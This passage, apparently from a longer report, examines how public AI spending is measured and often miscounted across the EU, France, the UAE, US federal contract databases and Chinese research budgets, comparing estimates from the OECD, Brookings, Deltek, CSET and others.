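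An EU regulation from January 2026 sets much lower binding limits. It caps the EU's contribution to its entire supercomputing programme at €4.12 billion, and its share of each gigafactory's capital cost at 17 percent. If all five gigafactories cost €20 billion together, the EU could pay up to €3.4 billion, or 1.7 percent of the €200 billion headline. National governments would add to this, but nobody has published how much. Some of the other money had been promised before. The €1 billion a year promised in 2018 reappeared as a milestone in the Commission's later Apply AI Strategy, with funding from the same programmes.

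### Estimating AI investment from economic statistics

Budgets alone cannot show whether the EU has met a target that includes private money. The Commission's Joint Research Centre developed another method, set out in *Estimating investments in General Purpose Technologies*. The method starts with a broad total from national statistics, such as a country's software spending, and multiplies it by an estimate of the AI share.

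In *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025) at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the Commission's AI Office applied a version of this method to 2023. For software, hardware and telecoms equipment, they multiplied each country's spending by the ratio of its AI patents to its patents in information and communication technology (ICT). Germany's ratio was 0.205, so they counted €6.1 billion of its roughly €30 billion in software spending as AI investment. They estimated the AI share of research, training, staff pay, brands and product design in similar ways, using patents, publications, university courses and student places.

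The result was €257 billion for the EU, with a range of €220 billion to €294 billion. About €69 billion of it was public. *What gets measured gets managed*, the OECD's summary of the work, concluded that the EU had largely met its target of €20 billion a year.

That conclusion is weak because the measure changed. Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, used the same general approach and put EU AI investment at €12.7 billion to €16 billion in 2020. The Joint Research Centre (2021) had expected €22.4 billion by 2025. Growth cannot explain most of the jump to €257 billion. Fonteneau and colleagues report that AI spending on software and databases grew by €39 billion, or 141.8 percent, between 2019 and 2023, which implies about €27.5 billion in 2019. That category alone exceeds Evas and colleagues' total for all AI investment in 2020.

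The patent ratios also produce some impossible results. Because the definitions of AI and ICT patents differ, Lithuania had more AI patents than ICT patents, giving it a ratio of 1.333. Its estimated AI spending on software, hardware and telecoms equipment was therefore a third higher than its total spending on them. Slovenia had no AI patents or AI specialists in the data, so its total was only €69 million, compared with Lithuania's €3.9 billion. When Fonteneau and colleagues mixed in other ratios, Romania's total rose by 77 percent and Lithuania's fell by 36 percent, but the EU total fell by only 6 percent because many of these changes cancel out.

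Other errors may push every country's figure in the same direction. About €101 billion of the EU total, or two-fifths, is pay for ICT specialists. Fonteneau and colleagues didn't know how many of these specialists worked on AI, so they estimated it from the number of university places in courses with AI content. For Romania, this implied that 57 percent of ICT specialists were AI specialists. The published range understates this uncertainty because it reflects how much the ratios vary between countries, which doesn't show whether university places match AI jobs.

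The €69 billion estimate of public investment needs particular caution. Fonteneau and colleagues counted all of public administration, education and health as public, so the figure includes private hospitals and excludes state-owned companies in other industries. They also had no public–private split for German spending on hardware and telecoms equipment, so they used the ratios from Austria and Sweden.

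The US figures allow a rough check on the method. Fonteneau and colleagues put US investment in AI research at €90 billion in 2023, with 26 percent of it public, or about €23 billion. The official US crosscut for FY2024 is $3.9 billion. The crosscut covers only federal computing research, but a gap of more than six times suggests that the method counts a lot of research with little AI in it. The EU figure is therefore best treated as a loose estimate of digital investment connected with AI, and should not be added to budget totals. Better statistics should follow from the 2025 international rules for national accounts, which list AI as an asset for the first time. Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national estimates under these rules by 2029 or 2030.

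### From a French pledge to yearly spending

France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, found in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that the state first planned €1,527 million for phase one of its AI strategy, from 2018 to 2022, and committed about €1,272 million. Research received €588 million instead of the planned €445 million, while higher education below doctoral level received none of the €128 million planned for it.

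Even these figures are approximate. Much of the money came from general programmes, and officials had kept no full record of which part was for AI. The auditors could not establish a reliable figure for private contributions.

The French government's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (February 2025) puts investment in research and technology since 2018 at more than €2.5 billion. The auditors' figures for state commitments in both phases add up to only €2.1 billion by the end of June 2025, four months later. The amounts planned for the two phases add up to €2.58 billion, so the government may have counted planned spending as investment.

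Phase two has enough detail to turn the headline into a yearly outlay:

| Step | Deduction | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Total announced in November 2021 | – | €2,100m |
| Take out money from funders other than the state | €600m | €1,500m |
| Take out cuts made before the final budget | €445m | €1,055m |
| Take out money not committed by June 30, 2025 | €225m | €830m |
| Take out commitments not yet paid | €541m | €289m |
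| Divide by two and a half years, from January 2023 | – | €116m a year |

Dividing the €2.1 billion headline figure by the three years from 2023 to 2025 would give €700 million a year, six times the actual figure for this period. Some of the difference is due to delay, as the state made its first commitments to the largest item, a group of university research centres, only in late 2024, three years after announcing it. If France pays the full €1,055 million over six years, it will average €176 million a year.

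The state had paid 35 percent of its commitments, or 27 percent of the €1.1 billion budget. The auditors' summary gives the 35 percent as a spending rate just after the budget figure, so anyone repeating this calculation could mistake it for the share of the budget spent.

Some payments may also not have reached a project yet. Phase two draws on France 2030, a €54 billion investment plan that distributes much of its money through specialised agencies. The French Sénat, the upper house of parliament, noted large cash surpluses in the accounts set up for these investments and a 19 percent fall in the plan's awards in 2025. An analyst who records transfers into such accounts as final spending will count money that has no recipient yet.

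### When a sovereign wealth fund invests

The next figure France announced was much larger. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the government, the member of parliament Valentin contrasts the auditors' findings with an announced €109 billion. News reports in February 2025 generally described this sum as private investment. It included €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) for a data centre campus in France.

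Calling the Emirati money private is misleading because one of the campus's main backers, MGX, is a technology investor that the emirate of Abu Dhabi set up in 2024. Its founding partners were Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), and G42, an AI company that Mubadala partly owns. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. In May 2025 MGX formed a joint venture for the campus with Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, and two private companies, Mistral AI and Nvidia.

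MGX's money can reasonably be counted as foreign investment in France or as state money in an estimate of what the Emirati state can mobilise, but adding a French total to an Emirati one would count the same euros twice. The UAE's federal budget would not resolve how to count the money, because Mubadala belongs to Abu Dhabi and invests outside that budget. As with a Chinese guidance fund, the state may also get its money back.

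MGX also backs an AI infrastructure fund with the asset manager BlackRock, Microsoft and other partners. The fund aims to raise $30 billion from investors and reach $100 billion with borrowing. Counting the full $100 billion as Emirati state spending would include other investors' money and loans. A cautious analyst would count only what MGX and other state-owned investors have paid in, and list it separately from budget spending.

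## US contract databases

Contract records show what a government has agreed to buy, from whom and for how much, while budgets show what it plans to spend. US agencies report their unclassified contracts to a public database, the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), and several companies sell searchable copies of it. Agencies committed a record $808 billion through these contracts in FY2025, including $521 billion from the Pentagon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026). The database doesn't mark which contracts are for AI, so analysts have to search for AI contracts, and their totals for the same year can differ by a factor of five or more.

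### From a contract record to an AI total

A contract record lists the agency, the vendor and the dates, and includes a short description of the purchase. It also has an industry (NAICS) code and a product or service code. FPDS has several fields for money. The "action obligation" is the amount one transaction adds to or subtracts from the government's commitment. The "base and all options value" is the contract's potential value.

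Many records are for umbrella agreements, which set terms and usually a spending ceiling. Agencies obligate money through the orders they then place under these agreements, as GovTribe's *Federal Contract Award Data Hierarchy* explains. In February 2026, for example, the Department of Homeland Security signed a five-year umbrella agreement with Palantir, a company that sells data analysis software. HigherGov lists a ceiling of $1 billion, existing orders that could pay up to $186.2 million, and obligations of $104.9 million. All three amounts are accurate, but the ceiling is almost ten times the amount obligated.

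The codes are little help in finding AI. The Palantir agreement has an industry code for software publishers and a service code for online business software, and a payroll system subscription could have the same codes. Analysts therefore search the descriptions for keywords, remove the false matches they notice, and add up one of the amounts listed for each remaining contract. Deltek uses this method for several technologies, and its *Federal Cybersecurity Spending in FY 2025, So Far* calls the results "admittedly not precise".

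A contract can also begin as ordinary software support and turn to AI years later. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of AI from Stanford University's HAI institute, counted US obligations only from when AI first appeared in the contract's record. Counting the whole contract would have included spending from years before it involved AI.

Officials sometimes put an amount in the wrong field. In September 2025 the State Department entered the ceilings of eight building maintenance awards as obligations, which added almost $22.7 billion to the FY2025 contract spending total. It reversed all but $70,800 of this in December. Deltek's *After a Strong FY 2025, Defense and Aerospace Contracting is Poised* (2026) gives a total of $834 billion, including the error. Removing it leaves $811 billion, close to Bloomberg Government's $808 billion. A smaller error of this kind in a set of AI contracts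 could easily go unnoticed.

### The Brookings series

A series of papers by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, shows the steepest growth of any count of federal AI contracts. The newest paper, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), uses records from the data company Leadership Connect and covers new contracts whose descriptions contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The series now has three batches, named here after the years Brookings gives them. The monthly figures and ratios in this table are calculated from the published totals.

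| | 2022 batch | 2024 batch | 2026 batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts dated | Oct 2016–Jan 2022 | Jan 2022–Sep 2023 | Sep 2023–Mar 2026 |
| Length | 63 months | 20 months | 30 months |
| Contracts | 472 | 489 | 1,743 |
| Obligations | $261m | $675m | $7.2bn |
| Potential value | $355m | $4.6bn | $91.8bn |
| Pentagon's share of potential value | 76% | 95% | 98.9% |
| Obligations per month | $4m | $34m | $240m |
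| Potential value per month | $6m | $228m | $3.1bn |
| Potential value ÷ obligations | 1.4 | 6.8 | 12.8 |

Denford and colleagues report that obligations rose by 966 percent and potential value by 1,912 percent between 2024 and 2026. Those percentages compare batch totals, and the 2026 batch covers ten more months than the 2024 batch. Per month, obligations grew about sevenfold rather than almost elevenfold, and potential value about thirteenfold rather than twentyfold.

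Even the sevenfold figure is uncertain, because Brookings has given two different periods for the 2024 batch. Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024) first presented the batch in *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* and said it covered the year to August 2023. If $675 million was the total for 12 months, monthly obligations have since grown only about fourfold.

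The 2024 totals may also include the earlier contracts. Larson and colleagues counted 657 Pentagon contracts, but the new batch had only 489 contracts in total, so their count must have been cumulative. If the dollar totals were also cumulative, the 2024 batch added $414 million in obligations. In that case, monthly obligations have since grown almost twelvefold if that batch covers 20 months, or sevenfold if it covers 12. The 2026 batch does not seem to be cumulative, since NASA's count fell from 115 contracts to 71. Monthly obligations therefore grew between fourfold and twelvefold.

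The newest batch is probably incomplete as well, because the Pentagon releases its contract data 90 days late. Denford and colleagues published in mid-May 2026, so they probably missed some Pentagon contracts from February and March.

Some published growth figures are wrong. Denford and colleagues say the Pentagon's potential value rose by 1,605 percent, but an increase from $4.3 billion to $90.7 billion is about 2,000 percent. A follow-up Brookings article, *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, says obligations grew from $355 million to $7.2 billion between 2024 and 2026, but the $355 million is the potential value of the 2022 batch. It is safer to quote the dollar amounts from the original papers and recalculate the growth.

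A more serious problem with the early figures is that "AI" can be part of a company's name. In the first paper, Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, the only vendors with more than five contracts in the main industry category were AI Solutions, AI Signal Research and AI Biosciences. AI Solutions had 69 contracts, 15 percent of the 472 in the 2022 batch. AI Signal Research was the top vendor by potential value, with more than $50 million of the $355 million. If the search picked up these companies for their names rather than their work, the starting point was too high and AI spending has grown faster than the series suggests.

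The first paper reported 663 contracts and more than $1 billion in spending, though only 504 of the contracts had a dollar value. The later papers give 472 contracts and $261 million for the same study, with no explanation for the change, so the 2022 batch is a poor baseline for any growth rate.

### Why potential value is almost 13 times obligations

Umbrella agreements explain most of the gap between the $91.8 billion in potential value and the $7.2 billion in obligations. The full ceiling of such an agreement enters the data when the agency signs it, while obligations build up over several years. Denford and colleagues found that contracts priced order by order accounted for the largest share of potential value.

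Keyword searches may widen the gap because each order has its own description. A search for "AI" can find an umbrella agreement and its ceiling but miss the obligations under it if the order descriptions mention only "software licences" or "technical support".

Most contracts in the 2024 batch had standard ceilings. The batch included 226 contracts with a maximum of $15 million and 25 with a maximum of $30 million, and agencies had obligated nothing under any of them. Their ceilings total $4.14 billion, about 98 percent of the potential value that the batch added. Larson and colleagues suspected that officials had set each ceiling at the most they were authorized to sign for. If so, almost all the growth in potential value up to 2023 reflects limits on officials' signing authority.

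Standard ceilings of that size cannot explain the total value of the 2026 batch. If its 1,743 contracts averaged the same potential value as those in the 2024 batch, about $9 million, they would add up to $16 billion. The remaining $76 billion or so, more than 80 percent of the total, would have to come from much larger agreements.

The ten biggest defence AI awards of FY2025 total $38.3 billion, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, including a $10 billion agreement for Palantir software across the Army. If the Brookings data include all ten, they make up 42 percent of the $91.8 billion in potential value, and the Army agreement alone makes up 11 percent. The overlap is probably only partial, because the list includes awards whose descriptions may not mention AI, such as a cybersecurity agreement. Still, a few dozen agreements seem likely to account for most of the potential value.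 *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, lists Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the companies that dominate the total.

Adding contract ceilings can also count the same money several times. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon to share a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. If each company's record shows the full ceiling, an analyst who adds the four will get $36 billion.

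Ceilings also inflate the Pentagon's share. The Pentagon has 98.9 percent of the potential value in the 2026 batch but 76 percent of the contracts. Deltek puts defence at 72 percent of AI obligations for FY2022–24, and Stanford HAI puts the Pentagon at 74 percent for 2024. Three-quarters is therefore a much better estimate of its share of AI contract spending than 98.9 percent.

### Other counts of federal AI contracts

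The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) produced the lowest count. Working with Govini, a company that analyses government data, it found 806 contracts that explicitly mentioned AI or machine learning. Agencies had spent $536 million on them since 2005, more than half of it in 2022. CSET said this was probably too low because it left out services in which AI was only one component and contracts whose text did not mention AI.

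Deltek's totals are higher because it searches for more keywords. Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Landscape, 2023* (2022) reports about $1.8 billion in AI obligations for FY2019–21, with annual obligations growing by $319 million from FY2019 to FY2021. Automation, augmented reality and virtual reality accounted for $153 million (48 percent) of that growth. Many of those purchases would not count as AI under a stricter definition.

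The choice of words probably also explains why Deltek's three-year totals jump around:

| Fiscal years | Deltek's AI obligations | Where the figure appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–21 | $1.8bn | *Federal Artificial Intelligence Landscape, 2023* |
| 2020–22 | $7.7bn | ExecutiveGov's *Federal Agencies Spent $7.7B on AI in Past 3 Fiscal Years* |
| 2021–23 | $4.8bn | Deltek's *Insights to Win More Federal AI Contracts* |
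| 2022–24 | $5.6bn | Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) |

Deltek must have changed what it counted between editions, because real growth cannot explain the jump from $1.8 billion to $7.7 billion. Both editions cover FY2020 and FY2021, for which the earlier one reported about $1.3 billion. To reach $7.7 billion, spending in FY2022 would have had to be about $6.4 billion, yet Deltek reported growth of only 36 percent over the three years. Its figures can therefore show a trend only within a single edition.

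The estimates are easiest to compare for a single year. These figures for 2022 are calculated from the published totals, and some are for the fiscal year and others for the calendar year:

| Count | Obligations in 2022 |
|---|---|
| CSET and Govini | $0.27bn to $0.54bn |
| Stanford HAI, contracts only | $0.58bn |
| Deltek, FY2022–24 edition | At most $1.8bn |
| Deltek, FY2020–22 edition | About $3.0bn |

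Large orders for general IT services may explain much of the gap between Stanford HAI's and Deltek's figures. Deltek attributes $3.5 billion of its $5.6 billion total to orders under Alliant 2, an umbrella contract for IT services. That is almost as much as the $3.9 billion Stanford HAI found in all federal AI contracts from 2013 to 2024. Deltek probably counted the full value of some orders in which AI was one task among many.

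Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Market Profile* reports $8.4 billion over four fiscal years, or $2.1 billion a year, close to Deltek's latest average of $1.9 billion. The 2026 Brookings batch averages $2.9 billion a year, the highest of the three, even though its search used the fewest words. Spending may have risen sharply after 2024, or a few large contracts may mention AI in their descriptions but also pay for much else.

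Federal spending on unclassified AI contracts seems to have been $1 billion to $3 billion a year in 2024 and 2025, which is less than 0.4 percent of federal contract spending. This range fits the Pentagon's official AI budget of about $1.8 billion for FY2024, since Deltek counts an average of $1.3 billion a year in defence AI contracts and some of the budget pays for things other than contracts.

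### Comparing the US with Europe

Stanford HAI also searched public contracts in Europe and found $3.7 billion for AI from 2013 to 2024. The UK accounted for $1.6 billion, Germany for $505 million and France for $320 million. In 2024, the UK total was $454 million, about two-thirds of the $690 million in US contracts, though this may not mean that Britain bought two-thirds as much AI as the US.

The two figures measure different things because the US figure is for obligations, while European agencies often buy through framework (umbrella) agreements and publish only the maximum value. Stanford HAI therefore presents the results separately. If US potential value were 6.8 times obligations, as in the 2024 Brookings batch, the comparable US figure would be about $4.7 billion, ten times the British one. The tenfold ratio is a rough guide at best, because some British contracts are not framework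 agreements and their published values may be close to what the agencies pay.

The European data also leave out grants, which make up most of the US total. Stanford HAI found $15.9 billion in US grants for AI from 2013 to 2024, four times as much as in contracts. Its 2024 figure of $5.05 billion is higher than the $3.9 billion that NITRD reports for all federal AI research in FY2024. The search probably counts the full value of many grants in which AI is only a tool, such as medical studies that use machine learning to read scans.

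### What contract searches miss

In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements. GAO chose the cases for variety, so the results do not represent all federal purchases, but they show how a text search can miss AI purchases.

None of the 13 has "AI" as a separate word in its name. They include Cyclops, which helps an Army combat vehicle find targets, and Persyst Analysis Software, which helps doctors detect seizures. The contract descriptions may be more explicit than the names, but an analyst searching for "artificial intelligence" cannot tell how many similar purchases the search missed.

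Some agencies acquire AI without asking for it. For example, the General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot. Updates to cloud services and office software can also add AI. CSET found 827 contracts that mentioned Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and 806 that mentioned AI or machine learning. Azure includes AI tools, but the contract records do not show how much agencies use them.

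This may be why AI use has grown so much faster than spending. Federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to the government's chief information officer, but the AI obligations Deltek tracked grew by only 6 percent from FY2022 to FY2024.

Deltek's count can also miss AI bought through subcontracts, because it covers only prime contracts, those the government signs directly. If a consulting company wins a contract for "analytical support" and pays an AI developer for part of the work, the database includes the contract's value but doesn't show that some of it paid for AI. Any contractor can also use Azure to do its work, so Microsoft's share of government AI spending is probably larger than the contracts in its own name suggest.

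Some contract records don't list a payment amount. CSET found 54 contracts with DataRobot, a company that sells AI software. The Pentagon had twice as many of these contracts as the Department of Homeland Security, but its records were more often missing the amount, so Homeland Security appeared to spend seven times as much.

Classified contracts do not appear in the public database. GAO selected its Pentagon cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities. Unlike most agencies, the Pentagon does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses.

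Agencies can also buy AI through agreements that fall outside normal procurement rules. The most common kind, "other transaction agreements", lets the Pentagon pay for research and prototypes on more flexible terms. Stanford HAI found 185 of these for AI from 2013 to 2024, worth $650 million. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed four more with leading AI companies, each with a $200 million ceiling, for a combined ceiling higher than the 2013 to 2024 total. The sums committed at signing can be far smaller, as with the OpenAI agreement.

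Some AI spending is harder to find. For NIPRGPT, a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, the Air Force worked with a non-profit institute under a "partnership intermediary agreement" and paid for expert help by placing an order under that agreement. A count limited to ordinary contracts would miss this order.

### Why agencies underestimate the cost

GAO found that agencies often buy AI as a service, with licences they have to keep renewing. Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed about procurement problems said AI costs were hard to understand. One vendor wanted about $300,000 per vehicle per year for the targeting software in the Army's new combat vehicle, the XM-30. Across the fleet, this would have cost more than $500 million a year, or at least $10 billion over 20 years, on top of the price of the vehicles. The Army rejected the offer and is looking for a cheaper way to license the software.

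Officials from Project Linchpin, which is building AI infrastructure for the Army, told GAO that government buyers often consider only the cost of training a model and overlook the cloud services and computing power needed to run it for years afterwards. Suppose an agency pays $2 million to develop a model and then $3 million a year to run it. Over five years of use, the system costs $17 million, but the contract that mentions AI may account for only the first $2 million. The rest may go through a general cloud contract, where a text search for AI will not find it.

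Pricing by use makes future spending even less predictable. The General Services Administration chose this method for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several AI models, because it expected most employees to use the service only lightly. That should save money at first, but the bill will rise if employees come to rely on USAi.

Other projects end early. By February 2026 agencies had retired three of GAO's 13 acquisitions, including one that never went into regular use, a system for finding signs of suicide risk in veterans' survey responses. The money spent on these projects remains in the contract data as AI spending, although they no longer provide the government with a working system.

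## Research grants and programmes: two estimates of Chinese public AI research

China publishes no total for public AI research comparable to the US crosscut. Its finance ministry publishes yearly science spending in broad categories, and some of its funding agencies list the projects they support. Two groups of American researchers used these records to estimate spending for 2018. One group estimated $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion, and the other estimated $138 million. The estimates differ mostly because the groups made different choices about what to count as AI and whether to scale up from the visible programmes to the rest of the budget.

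### CSET's estimate, step by step

Acharya and Arnold, the CSET researchers who made the higher estimate, started with the finance ministry's figures for combined central and local government spending. In 2018 this was 64.9 billion yuan for basic research and 371.8 billion for applied research and experimental development (turning research into new products and processes). To estimate how much of each amount went to AI, they extrapolated from a programme whose projects they could see.

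For basic research, they used the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of such work, and estimated AI's share of its funding in two ways. A keyword search of titles and abstracts in Dimensions, a database of research grants, found 1,268 AI grants worth $118 million, or 3.1 percent of the foundation's grant money. In the foundation's own accounts, AI made up 1.2 percent of its main programme, or 3.2 percent with automation included. They settled on a range of 1 to 3 percent. When they ran the same keywords on Chinese academic articles from 2018, 3.2 percent matched. This is mild support for the estimate, since a second search with the same keywords will tend to repeat the mistakes of the first.

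For applied research and development they used the National Key R&D Programs, which fund work towards practical goals through open calls for proposals. They reviewed 40 calls from October 2018 to August 2019, which offered 13.6 billion yuan for 594 sub-projects. The descriptions were so brief that a long list of technical terms, including "machine learning" and "neural network", found nothing at all. The tests therefore had to rely on more general words:

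- The strict test accepted sub-projects that mentioned AI or data mining, or that combined "intelligent" or "smart" with "system" or "control". It marked 22 sub-projects, or 3.7 percent.
- The generous test accepted any mention of words such as "smart", "robot" or "autonomous", even if the word appeared only in the description of the parent programme. It marked 85, or 14.3 percent.

When each programme's money was divided equally among its sub-projects, these figures became 3 and 13 percent of the funding. Acharya and Arnold then lowered the 13 percent to 10, because much of that money was for robotics and "smart" infrastructure, where hardware could account for most of the cost. They based this cut on judgement rather than measurement, and it reduced the upper estimate by about $1.6 billion.

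They had no defence projects to examine. They treated all 308.8 billion yuan of the ministry's unexplained science spending as military, though they thought this highly unlikely. They counted 60 percent of it as research and development, a share based on Yutao Sun and Cong Cao's study of Chinese defence agencies in 2011. They then assumed that 1 to 10 percent of that research and development went to AI, because they had no evidence that the military favoured AI more or less than civilian agencies did.

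| Part of the 2018 budget | Research money | AI share | AI research, yuan | AI research, dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9bn yuan | 1–3% | 0.65bn–2bn | $0.09bn–0.29bn |
| Applied research and development | 371.8bn yuan | 3–10% | 11bn–37bn | $1.6bn–5.4bn |
| Presumed defence research | 185bn yuan | 1–10% | 1.8bn–19bn | $0.3bn–2.7bn |
| Total | 622bn yuan | 2–9% | 13.5bn–57.5bn | $2.0bn–8.4bn |

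Applied research and development makes up more than four-fifths of the low total and almost two-thirds of the high one, so the result depends mainly on a keyword search of 594 short descriptions. The budget figures are much more reliable than the AI shares. Figures from China's statistics bureau and finance ministry for total public research spending in 2017 differed by about 13 percent, while the strict and generous AI shares differ more than fourfold before rounding.

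The defence row is the weakest. Sun and Cao studied only central government spending, which made up only about 88 billion of the 308.8 billion yuan. The other 221 billion or so was local. (Acharya and Arnold give 300 billion in a note, which must be a slip because the two parts would then exceed the total.) If only the central money was military, the estimate for defence AI research falls to between $0.08 billion and $0.77 billion. Acharya and Arnold included the local money partly because unexplained central spending was lower in 2018 than in 2011, and they doubted that military research had shrunk.

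Acharya and Arnold's figure of 185 billion yuan implies that defence research tripled in seven years. If defence research had grown only as fast as the public research that China reports to the OECD, the figure would be about 140 billion yuan, and the top of the defence range would be $2.0 billion instead of $2.7 billion. A correction of this size matters little because the high end of the total estimate is already four times the low end. Acharya and Arnold asked readers to treat the total only as a rough order of magnitude, "a few billion dollars".

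### The stricter count

Colvin and colleagues worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Their 2020 study had the narrower purpose of finding Chinese spending that could fairly be compared with the AI category in the US crosscut. The money had to come from the central government, go mainly to AI and mainly to research, and be likely to reach the recipients.

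They also kept the crosscut's rule about neighbouring categories and wrote a working test for each one. Under these tests, a self-contained driverless car is robotics, a car that depends on a network of other vehicles is a networked physical system, and diagnostic software that uses machine learning among other techniques is health technology, so none of the three counts as AI.

This rule made little difference to the science foundation's figures. Colvin and colleagues collected awards from seven of its programmes, which made up about 70 percent of its direct funding, and sorted them by the foundation's own subject codes. They accepted five codes, including machine learning and natural language processing, and left out two that mixed AI with other subjects. Awards under the five codes came to 210 million yuan ($32 million), or 1.0 percent of the money examined. Both studies therefore have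 a low figure of about 1 percent for basic research, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both relied on the foundation's own labels.

The rule mattered far more for the Key R&D Programs. Colvin and colleagues had better data here than CSET, because they found award announcements that gave the amount for each project. The announcements covered 1,216 projects in 62 programmes, worth 21.98 billion yuan in total. A keyword search marked 61 projects, but after reading the descriptions, the researchers classified only 11 of them as AI under the US definition, so the search had a precision of 18 percent. Those 11 were worth 162 million yuan ($24 million), or 0.7 percent of the total. Another 33 fitted neighbouring categories such as data management and robotics, and the other 17 apparently fitted none.

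The third and largest part of the $138 million was a state "megaproject" called New Generation Artificial Intelligence, with a budget of 870 million yuan for 16 research tasks. Six of the tasks did not count as AI under the test, including work on unmanned systems and on cooperation between people and machines. Dividing the budget equally among all 16 tasks gave 540 million yuan ($82 million) for the other ten.

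The $82 million was probably meant to cover the whole project, which runs three to five years. Spread over that period, it would be $16 million to $27 million a year, and the total for the three programmes would fall from $138 million to between $72 million and $83 million. The published total would then overstate one year's spending in these programmes. It can still be read as a minimum for AI research as a whole, because it leaves out most of the research budget.

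Colvin and colleagues chose not to scale these figures up to all public research. The foundation and the Key R&D Programs were the only sources with enough published data to examine in full, and together they accounted for only about 10 percent of China's roughly $60 billion in non-defence public research. The rest included regular funding for universities and the institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which publish much less about individual projects. Both groups had also chosen programmes already known to fund AI, so the 10 percent was not a random sample. If AI made up a smaller share of the other 90 percent, scaling up would overstate the total.

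That is a good reason not to subtract a Chinese total from an American one and report the difference. It matters less for an order-of-magnitude estimate, where being off by a factor of two is acceptable. The bias could also run the other way, since Colvin and colleagues thought that local governments might spend more on AI research than the central government does.

Grant money also understates what research costs the Chinese state. The foundation's grants do not cover the salaries of senior researchers, which universities and institutes pay from other public funds. American science grants can cover part of a salary, so the $32 million bought more research than the same sum would in the US.

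### How much of the gap comes from the definition

Applying the 0.7 percent share to the 371.8 billion yuan that CSET used for applied research and development gives 2.6 billion yuan, or about $0.4 billion. CSET's range for the same spending was $1.6 billion to $5.4 billion, 4 to 14 times as much. The $0.4 billion figure is only an illustration. Colvin and colleagues would reject it as an estimate because it depends on the kind of scaling up that they ruled out.

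The comparison also mixes the effect of the definition with differences between the two samples, which covered different calls and amounts of money. Using a single sample avoids this problem. In Colvin and colleagues' data, the 33 projects in neighbouring categories were worth about 610 million yuan, and adding them to the 11 AI projects raises the share from 0.7 to 3.5 percent.

| Test for AI in the Key R&D Programs | Share of money | Applied to 371.8bn yuan |
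|---|---|---|
| Colvin and colleagues: AI is the main subject | 0.7% | $0.4bn |
| The same sample, with neighbouring categories added | 3.5% | $1.9bn |
| CSET, strict keywords | 3% | $1.6bn |
| CSET, generous keywords, rounded down | 10% | $5.4bn |
| CSET, generous keywords, as measured | 13% | $7.0bn |

The definition of AI alone changes the result almost fivefold. With neighbouring categories included, the second study's share is slightly above CSET's strict one, so the two groups nearly agree at the low end about what the Chinese government was funding. The rest of CSET's range comes from words such as "smart" and "robot", which can describe a lot of engineering that involves little AI.

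The best share to use for estimating a total is probably between 0.7 and 3.5 percent, because the lower figure leaves out all the AI in robotics and data projects and the higher one counts those projects in full. US agencies reported that about a third of their civilian AI research in the FY2020 request was outside the AI category. If the same were true in China, the AI share would be about 1.1 percent in the Key R&D Programs and 1.5 percent in the foundation. Scaling up those shares, again only as an illustration, gives about $0.7 billion for Chinese civilian AI research in 2018, compared with the $974 million that US agencies requested. CSET's range for the same Chinese research was $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion. Which country appears to spend more can therefore depend on whether both totals use the same definition.

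### What the estimate could rule out

In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, said that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. Jamieson did not say that this was government money or research spending, and did not publish a method. Commentators nevertheless treated the $70 billion as public research spending. An opinion article in The Hill, for example, compared it with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon reportedly planned to spend on AI research in FY2020.

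Acharya and Arnold had only low to moderate confidence in their figure of a few billion dollars, but moderate to high confidence that the Chinese government was not spending tens of billions a year on AI research. This is reasonable, because an estimate of $4 billion depends on getting several uncertain shares about right, while a limit of $20 billion holds unless all of those shares are far too low.

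The top of CSET's range already assumes that all the unexplained science money was military and that the generous keywords gave nearly the right AI shares. Doubling every AI share at the top of the range, to 6 percent of basic research and 20 percent of the rest, would give only about $17 billion. None of the direct evidence suggested shares that high. Besides the grant and article counts, Acharya and Arnold informally checked a list of 230 state laboratories and found AI terms in the names or descriptions of fewer than 10 percent.

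The ministry's totals also limit how much public money could have gone to AI research. All declared public research spending in 2018 came to $63 billion, so China could not have spent $70 billion on AI unless much of the money was outside that total. Even $20 billion would have taken almost a third of declared spending, or 22 percent with presumed defence research included, while China was also paying for new aircraft, a space station and vaccines. China might have under-reported its research spending, but officials had a reason to exaggerate it because the government was pressing for more research.

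This limit applies only to research recorded in the ministry's science accounts. It excludes purchases of AI systems, guidance-fund investments, companies' own spending and any military research paid for from other accounts. Jamieson may have meant to include some of this spending, so CSET's work refutes the popular reading of the forecast but doesn't test the forecast itself.

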